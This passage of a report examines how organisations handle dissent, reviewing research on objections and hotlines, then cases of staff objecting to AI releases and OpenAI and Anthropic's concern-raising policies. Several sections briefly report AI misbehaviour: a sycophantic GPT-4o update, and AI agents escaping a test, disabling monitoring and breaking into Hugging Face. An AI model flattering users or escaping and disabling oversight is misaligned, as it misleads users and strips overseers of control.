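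Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who had heard a sincere dissenter were more likely to consider other views. In 2001 Nemeth and two colleagues published a follow-up that measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. This time some participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. The sincere dissenter led to better results than every kind of devil's advocate, including one who believed what he was saying.

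In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. This helps explain what happened to George Ball, the official who doubted the Vietnam War. His colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate, which may have weakened his arguments even though he meant them.

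Research on business decisions is more favourable to devil's advocates. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate attacked a plan's assumptions than when they simply got an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research also favours dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans based on opposite assumptions. Most such experiments used students, but in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner tested fast-rising middle managers and found that both techniques produced better decisions than ordinary consensus.

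Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings can both be true. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no dissenter, and Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate can be better than no dissenter and worse than a sincere one. The business experiments also gave the devil's advocate a plan to criticise, and someone can look for the weak assumptions in a plan without caring much about the outcome.

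Lindred Greer, a professor at Stanford's business school, told MacBride (2015) that teams need a constructive, careful devil's advocate. In the pattern she studied, one person might point out the weaknesses in a team's approach so tactfully that the others don't see it as a conflict. A recorded objection can hardly have that effect, because everyone involved knows it is a dispute.

It may also matter whether the dissenter has any part in the decision. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (De Dreu and West, 2001) reported two studies of work teams in which dissent was associated with more innovation only when members participated heavily in decisions. This is a correlation, and an innovative team can still have poor judgment. But it gives some reason to doubt the effectiveness of procedures like the State Department's Dissent Channel, where the author sends a message and then waits for a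 reply.

### Having to justify a decision

Other experiments are about the leader, who may have to justify her decision. Lerner and Tetlock found that having to do so helps only under certain conditions. In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions, on tape, to a liberal stranger, a conservative stranger, or a stranger whose politics they weren't told.

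Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half did so afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Completely one-sided thoughts got a 1, and thoughts that covered two sides without connecting them got a 3.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Average score, thoughts before opinion | Average score, thoughts after opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
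| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people hadn't yet given an opinion, their thinking was most complex if they didn't know what the other person believed. If they did know, they tended to shift towards that person's opinion. People who had already given an opinion thought about the issues more one-sidedly when they expected to defend it than when nobody asked them to justify themselves.

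Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, began his meeting with critics of the Orion heat shield by announcing that he had accepted the decision to fly. If he was like the people in this experiment, having to defend the decision in front of two reporters would have made him less open to the critics' arguments. A leader should therefore learn early that she will have to sign a named risk acceptance, before she has told anyone what she intends to do. It would also help if she couldn't guess what her readers want to hear. A future inquiry is a better audience in this respect than a board known to want the product released.

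These effects are fairly small, with even the best average only about 2 out of 7. Someone can also consider both sides and still choose the wrong one. Philip Tetlock himself told Beck (2017) in an interview that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, explain another limit with the example of analysts judging which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. An analyst who fears blame for missing one will raise more alarms, including more false ones, without getting any better at telling the countries apart. To improve his judgment, his agency would have to give him better information or get him to reason better. Similarly, a chief executive who fears an inquiry may cancel more harmful releases and more harmless ones. That could be worth it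 if accidents are much worse than delays, but a recorded objection is more valuable if it also tells her something she didn't know.

Tetlock and Mellers also compare judging people by how they reach their conclusions with judging them by whether they turn out to be right. People can meet the first standard with paperwork that looks rigorous. Judging by results penalises people for bad luck and encourages them to make easy predictions. But it can help dissenters, who may damage their careers by taking an unpopular position, because an organisation that tracks who was right can compensate them later.

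### How a release meeting differs from a student experiment

A meeting about whether to release an AI model is somewhat like a hidden profile, because the people who tested the model, the people who built its safeguards and the people who talk to customers all know different things. Left to themselves, they will probably spend most of the meeting on what they all already know. In the pilot experiment, groups mentioned 79% of the facts that every member had and 55% of the facts that only one member had.

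But the students knew that there was a right answer and that their partners had facts they lacked. People in a release meeting may not suspect that they are missing any facts, and they may never find out whether they made the right decision. The facts they have to weigh also differ greatly in importance, and a single test result could matter more than all the rest.

The students were also equals and had very little at stake. They got nine euros each, members of successful groups could win a music voucher in a raffle, and their choice of pilot couldn't harm their careers. Decisions had to be unanimous, so even a lone dissenter had a veto, which an engineer rarely has. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is useless if people don't express it, and that members of real organisations often keep quiet. For these reasons, their experiment probably overstates how much disagreement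 would help in a company. On the other hand, the students weren't experts, and a specialist with strong evidence might persuade colleagues more often than a student with a slight preference for Candidate C.

A more basic difference is that the students argued face to face with the people making the decision, rather than in writing. If the benefit comes from a longer conversation, as it seems to have done here, a leader who reads an objection alone and sends back a polite reply will miss most of that benefit. NASA's rule that both sides must write up their dispute together is closer to the experiment's conditions.

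### Company hotlines

A whistleblower hotline is a telephone line or website through which employees can report misconduct, often anonymously. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study of the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. The reports covered matters such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety. The researchers could measure how actively each company used its system, partly from the number of reports, but they didn't see the text of the reports or any names.

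Companies that used their systems more faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The figures below are for an increase in use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* reports that these companies also received fewer and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch found no sign that more internal reports were associated with more reports to regulators, which some managers might have feared.

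This correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Stubben and Welch point out that if companies with more wrongdoing had both more reports and more lawsuits, heavier hotline use would be associated with more lawsuits, which is the opposite of what they found. If differences in wrongdoing distorted their results, the true benefit is probably larger than it looks.

It is harder to rule out that good management causes both heavier hotline use and fewer lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage its staff to report problems and also get sued less for other reasons. Stubben and Welch's data are consistent with this. Heavy users of hotlines were more profitable, while companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but they can't measure a chief executive's honesty from a balance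 sheet. A much stronger test would be to choose at random which companies promote their hotlines and compare them with the rest.

The results undermine the assumption that a company with many reports must be a bad one. A company with few reports may not be a good one either, since its hotline may not work. When the Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes tried out company hotlines, he found disconnected numbers and emails that bounced. One person he reached didn't know it was the hotline.

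There is also good evidence that employees know things their managers don't. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of research on the financial sector, cites data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips uncovered 43% of workplace fraud cases, compared with 14% for internal audits. About half the tips came from employees. These are shares of detected fraud, and nobody knows how much went undetected.

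Stubben and Welch later studied a larger set of more than two million reports with two other researchers. Stubben, Burris and colleagues found in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports of a problem than firsthand ones. This is surprising, since a witness should know more. Managers may suspect that people who report their own experiences have a personal motive. If they treat objections to decisions the same way, an engineer might do better to have a colleague from another team present the objection, but nobody seems to have tested this.

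### Retaliation

Employees who report misconduct have reason to fear the consequences. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, that person was fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

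That figure comes from major scandals at companies whose leaders often had a lot to hide, so an engineer can't use it to judge how likely she is to suffer for criticising a product. The US nuclear regulator's surveys cover more relevant kinds of objection, but very few objectors answered them. To get a good estimate, researchers would have to follow everyone who objected at many ordinary companies and compare their careers with those of similar colleagues who kept quiet.

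There is better evidence that fear of losing a job keeps people silent. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired. Workers then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

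The additional violations suggest that many of the new complaints were justified. If generous benefits had only encouraged unfounded complaints, complaints would have risen but the regulator would have found few more violations. Governments don't usually raise unemployment benefits because a particular factory has become dangerous, so these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the hotline study.

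Higher benefits reduce what a worker loses to retaliation, but they don't punish the employer. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied a legal change that does. American employers can normally fire people for almost any reason, but many states came to forbid firing them for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially in those states. Johnson and colleagues attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this rule.

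They measured injuries, not reports, so it isn't clear that workers spoke up more. Employers may have made workplaces safer because they could no longer get rid of workers who claimed compensation. It would still be surprising if a penalty for retaliation had no effect on how many people speak up, since reducing the money workers lose when unemployed clearly had one.

### Misconduct and contested judgments

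The students in the experiments disagreed about a choice they hadn't yet made, while hotline reports mostly allege past wrongdoing. An investigator can often establish whether the wrongdoing happened. If a tester at an AI company falsified safety test results, a colleague who knew could report it to a hotline, and the research by Stubben and Welch would be relevant. It would be much less so for a colleague who accepts the results but thinks the remaining risk is too high. An investigator couldn't confirm or refute her report, and overruling her wouldn't usually lead to a lawsuit unless something went wrong.

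The experiments are more relevant to her, but only up to a point, because they involve questions with a right answer that a group can find by pooling its facts. Two people who know all the same facts can still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking, and no amount of discussion will reveal a right answer.

The research on fear is probably the most applicable to release decisions, because someone who might lose her job has the same reason to keep quiet whether she wants to report a theft or oppose a release. She may even have more to fear when she opposes a release, since laws against retaliation mostly protect people who report wrongdoing.

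Timing also matters more for a leader deciding on a release. A company that learns of a theft six months late can still fire the thief and perhaps recover the money, but an objection to a release loses much of its value once the product is out. By then the leader has publicly committed herself, and in Tetlock's experiment people were worst at considering the other side after they had made such a commitment.

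## AI release decisions that staff objected to

AI companies don't publish their employees' objections, so outsiders usually learn of them from leaked messages, lawsuits or people who have left. These accounts tend to appear only after something has gone wrong or someone has lost a job. Disputes that ended quietly are mostly missing from the public record, whether or not the objecting staff got their way.

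### Uber's test cars

In early 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona and Pennsylvania. The previous autumn it had reduced the crew of each car from two employees to one. On 13 March Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed senior executives and company lawyers about safety. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that Uber rarely fired bad drivers, and that some drivers seemed badly trained. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he added. He wanted Uber to put two people in every car again and cut the fleet by 85%.

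Five days later one of the cars, with a single operator on board, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone. The board also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators, which was one of Miller's main complaints.

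Miller didn't predict the software fault, but a second person in the car might well have been watching the road. An executive could still easily have dismissed him at the time, because most of Uber's earlier crashes could be blamed on other drivers. The board counted 37 crashes in the previous 18 months involving Uber cars that were driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

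He also wrote so late that even the US nuclear regulator's fastest target for answering an objection, eleven business days, would have been too slow. Someone at Uber would have had to stop the cars in response to his email, before checking whether he was right.

The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Uber responded that it would resume testing only after making safety improvements. It restarted in Pittsburgh the same month with fewer cars and two employees in each, much as Miller had asked. Miller's warning made Uber's leaders look worse, but it didn't make them legally responsible. A county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

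### Google's Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month an employee wrote on an internal forum, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in April. Some staff who tested Bard had found that its advice on landing a plane or scuba diving could get people killed. Bloomberg relied on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, most of them unnamed.

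Google also had a formal review. The New York Times reported that two employees whose job was to assess AI products tried to stop the release of Bard, and that their director, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the assessment. Both outlets relied on anonymous sources for what she did, but Gennai responded on the record. She said that the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to go ahead because Bard was an experiment. She also said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the list, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision after she sent it to them.

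In both accounts, including Gennai's own, the reviewers had no say in whether Google released Bard, so the leaders could have read a long list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it opposed the release. Similarly, on the morning of the Challenger launch, William Lucas read a page that mentioned the cold seals but not that the engineers still disagreed. The US nuclear regulator prevents this by requiring managers to attach any non-concurrence to the document when it goes to the commissioners.

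Bard opened to the public on 21 March, with a waiting list, and only in the United States and Britain. Google told the Times that it had made the release a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the objections had some effect, though a company worried about its reputation might have started small anyway. The objectors were right that Bard made things up. No death is publicly known to have resulted from its advice, but that is weak evidence that releasing it was a reasonable risk, just as safe landings were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe to fly.

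### OpenAI's expert testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI overrode objections from its own staff and released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them even when they were angry, impulsive or deluded. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later. It explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) and admitted that it regretted overriding its staff.

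Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model to check how it behaves, said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update based on the test results and the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

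Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't quantify their concern. OpenAI later said it would let impressions like theirs block a release even when the measurements looked good. This is a real change in procedure, which OpenAI attributes to having ignored the testers. However, OpenAI wrote its account after a public embarrassment and didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine.

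The most successful written objection at an AI company was to the firing of its chief executive. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which covers the 2026 trial, reports that one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 was Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 to users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Senior employees had also complained about Altman, mainly because he avoided conflict. After the firing, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and within a week he was back. The letter worked because OpenAI couldn't have survived without the people who signed it. Albert Hirschman thought that licensed dissenters like George Ball gave up this threat to leave.

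### Sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotic content for adults in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported that Altman publicly defended the plan after an outcry. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

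The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, relying partly on unnamed sources. According to Futurism's summary, Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed the plan. TechSpot adds that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI denied dismissing her over anything she had raised at work.

Both statements could be true, since OpenAI might have believed a false accusation. OpenAI hasn't published an investigation file, which might show whether the accusation was true. It's also unclear from the reports whether she put her objection in writing, whether she raised it before Altman announced the plan, or whether anyone senior answered it. Either way, her dismissal may discourage her former colleagues from raising objections.

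In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. The company wanted more research on how sexual conversations with a chatbot affect people. This is one of the few reported cases where an AI company gave up a planned release that its staff had criticised, though investors, who can be harder to ignore, had also objected. Altman had defended the plan in public, and Philip Tetlock's experiments suggest that doing so should have made him less open to the arguments against it.

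### The Tumbler Ridge debate

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a user. This was an operating decision, not a release, but it is the best example so far of how people interpret an AI company's internal debate once a disaster has happened.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it found only later. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at a local school, and then herself.

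The Wall Street Journal revealed later that month that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered this, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news story reposted by MCAC, a Maryland security centre. A spokesperson told the press that the conversations had not met the company's standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

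Nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and a Fortune (2026) article on Altman's apology give conflicting summaries of the Journal's article. Victims' lawyers later gave a third version, which OpenAI disputes (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

| Account | What staff wanted | Who decided |
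| --- | --- | --- |
| The Decoder, from the Journal | About a dozen discussed telling the police | Management |
| Fortune, from the Journal | About a dozen debated telling the police | The same group of staff |
| 30 complaints filed in September 2026, in Bond | Investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, with Altman's approval |
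| Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Bond | His quoted statement doesn't say | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs; the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon |

Blame depends heavily on which account is true. If a dozen people argued about a hard case and settled on doing nothing, the company's threshold may have been too high, but nobody was ignored. If trained investigators recommended a referral and the public relations department stopped it, the company overrode a warning for a bad reason. The lawyers make this second allegation "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but can't yet prove it. Kwon called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that politics or public relations had played any part. A dated record of who recommended what and who overruled whom would quickly settle the question. It might clear Lehane, who isn't a defendant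 but is accused by name in the complaints.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In February, OpenAI had told the Canadian government that under its revised rules it would refer the same account to the police.

The old threshold is hard to judge without knowing how many other accounts OpenAI's staff had argued about, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Many people write about violence and never commit any, and a company that reported them all would send the police to many harmless teenagers. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later, either. The families know about the one account whose user carried out the shooting, and in hindsight the discussion of it among a dozen employees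 looks like a warning to the company.

### The pauses of late 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models because, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Altman also cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, meaning they sometimes pursued aims their developers hadn't intended.

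OpenAI didn't mention staff objections as a reason for the pause. The article's closest link to them is an argument by Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman's idea is plausible, and it would mean that departures influenced OpenAI more than memos did, but he doesn't work there and gave no evidence that Altman reasoned this way.

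A petition called *Pacing the Frontier* gathered 394 signatures at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The petition was about the speed of the whole industry, not a particular release, so leaders can support its general aim without holding back any model. The leading AI companies have signed a *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

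A week after OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety and alignment teams, they wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies, warning that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the company's most serious accident, in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

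An outsider can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the three had shared, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by people who criticised it less. Korbak and colleagues say that conduct the company treated as normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October. If they are right, uncertainty about the rules could be enough to silence people who have done nothing wrong. Safety researchers often have to share details with outside experts to find out whether a worry is justified, and they may not do so if they can't tell what is allowed.

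Employees also told reporters about their doubts. Mills's November article on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful systems. Some wanted to keep the models inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

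Keeping a model inside the company offers limited protection because staff and automated agents still use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Six days after the article came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The article is unlikely to have caused it, because the spokesperson had already told Mills that Anthropic had put off training a recent model for security reasons. If that was the same delay, the company had decided on it before the article appeared.

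Staff could still have persuaded Amodei earlier and in private, and Mills describes plenty of internal debate. But neither she nor the companies identify an objection that led to the August pause or the November delay. Both decisions were in line with what worried employees wanted, but the companies also faced the July break-in, dangerous test results and hostile politicians, any of which might have been enough to prompt them.

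### Staff warnings in court

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI now regularly accuse it of ignoring its staff. Their complaints usually don't include enough evidence to prove this, because lawyers write them before they can force the company to hand over its files.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" to rush out GPT-4o in 2024, and that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week. It quotes an anonymous employee from a July 2024 Washington Post article, who said that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI told the Post at the time that it hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

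The complaint also quotes a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and implies that Altman heard this, promised to do better and then released GPT-4o anyway. But Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, posted those words on 17 May 2024, after he had resigned and four days after GPT-4o came out. Altman therefore couldn't have ignored that post when he decided to release the model. Leike may well have said similar things inside the company before the launch, and a written record of that would be much stronger evidence for the complaint.

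When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, told reporters that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). But in the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims direct knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleges the rest on information and belief.

California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says it "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. The signs described are things the agents did. In its argument, the state cites no memo or email in which an employee objected to the tests.

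California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies mostly on the company's own disclosures. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and had made only 27 of those incidents public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's announcement that agents had disabled its monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI said that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about what went wrong.

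The complaint attributes to "current and former employees" a warning of a "meaningful risk" that AI progress soon leads to an irreversible loss of control. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of 'catastrophic' loss of control* attributes the same words to Paul Christiano, who said them publicly as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, so he may be one of the former employees the state meant. But his statement was a public one about AI in general, not an objection filed before the July tests.

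If any recorded staff objection exists, California doesn't appear to have had it when it sued. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The court could order the company to produce more, including anything its engineers wrote to one another before the attack. A company lawyer who expects such an order has a reason to tell staff to put less in writing, but an engineer who is worried about the next test has a reason to record her concerns, since a dated email might be the only proof that she objected.

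## The channels AI companies have, and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic have published promises about how they will handle written concerns from staff, including concerns about an upcoming release. These promises are fairly recent, and OpenAI's followed a dispute about the contracts that departing staff had to sign.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had stopped trusting OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the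 clause, and that it embarrassed him. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise.

The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

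OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, a month before the Vox article. That October, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. But the *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2024) was mainly about misconduct, which didn't help someone who thought a legal release was too dangerous. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, in the AI publication Transformer, pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

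### OpenAI's process for safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised that January, is much closer to a dissent channel. Anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, may use it anonymously. OpenAI now treats an "AI safety concern" as separate from misconduct. It can be any good-faith worry that the company's products could harm customers, other people or society. The examples include weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process, so an employee can object to a release without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

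OpenAI's Compliance team reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, not whether the objector is right. If the decision passes that check, the team can close the concern. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The process doesn't resolve disagreements or even ensure that leaders see them, because Compliance can close a concern on its own.

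A check like this would have caught some of the failures in earlier cases. Arnold Aldrich didn't know that engineers had opposed the Challenger launch, and Google's leaders reportedly got a review of Bard without the reviewers' recommendation against releasing it. A compliance officer could have spotted either problem without technical expertise. But the check would have done little for the testers who thought a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. The people who decided to release it already knew about the testers' impression, so Compliance could reasonably have closed the case.

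OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, welcomes these deadlines in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). However, the policy sets no deadline for a safety concern, and a release doesn't have to wait while Compliance considers one.

The two categories are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, which can't lead to one. An employee who notices that someone has skipped a required test usually doesn't know whether it was intentional, so she can't predict which process will apply.

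OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The company could hardly promise never to criticise the work of anyone who had once objected to something. But the diplomat Arthur Purcell's superiors punished him with poor ratings, and nuclear regulators complained of the same thing. The exception therefore covers one of the most common alleged forms of reprisal, which is also one of the hardest to prove.

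AIWI counts 8 of its 13 recommendations for the old policy as fully or partly addressed in the new one. Objectors still have no right to appeal the outcome, for example, and OpenAI doesn't commit to reporting how often staff use the process. It's also unclear how independent Compliance is from the executives whose decisions it may have to question.

OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most disagreements, but NASA's managers could probably have said that many of their launch decisions met the same standard. Someone who follows the advice may decide not to file a concern about a decision that was made carefully and honestly but is still mistaken.

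### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy or comment on a draft Risk Report. Comments are better suited to disagreeing with a judgment, but nobody has to reply to them.

The process for reporting breaches has stronger safeguards. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report, and the choices include at least one executive who doesn't work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, the choices must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but sets no deadline. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board and may tell the public.

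In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that employees could also ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help people who can't tell whether they have found a violation or just a bad decision. Outside research partners also seemed able to use an earlier version of the reporting policy, which AIWI reviewed. Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under separate policies that weren't public at the time.

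| Route | Covers a disagreement about risk? | Who deals with it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: misconduct | No | An investigation team | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days |
| OpenAI: AI safety concern | Yes | Compliance and subject experts | None |
| Anthropic: possible breach of the policy | No | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | "Promptly" |
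| Anthropic: comment on a Risk Report | Yes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None, and no duty to reply |

None of these four routes holds up a release, and neither company commits to publishing how often people use them.

Anthropic's policy is unusual in requiring the company to look back at decisions that haven't obviously gone wrong. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must revisit certain decisions since the last report to use a powerful model internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable. This could help correct investigators' habit of rereading only the records of decisions that ended in disaster. But the requirement covers only internal uses that would otherwise escape review, and no one has to check what objectors had predicted. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions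 were good.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. In their public codes of conduct, Google and Meta tell staff to report violations and forbid retaliation, but a release that someone considers reckless may not violate those codes. AIWI doubts that the three companies' internal procedures are better than OpenAI's. They could be, but a job applicant has no way to compare them.

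### Disagreement in public

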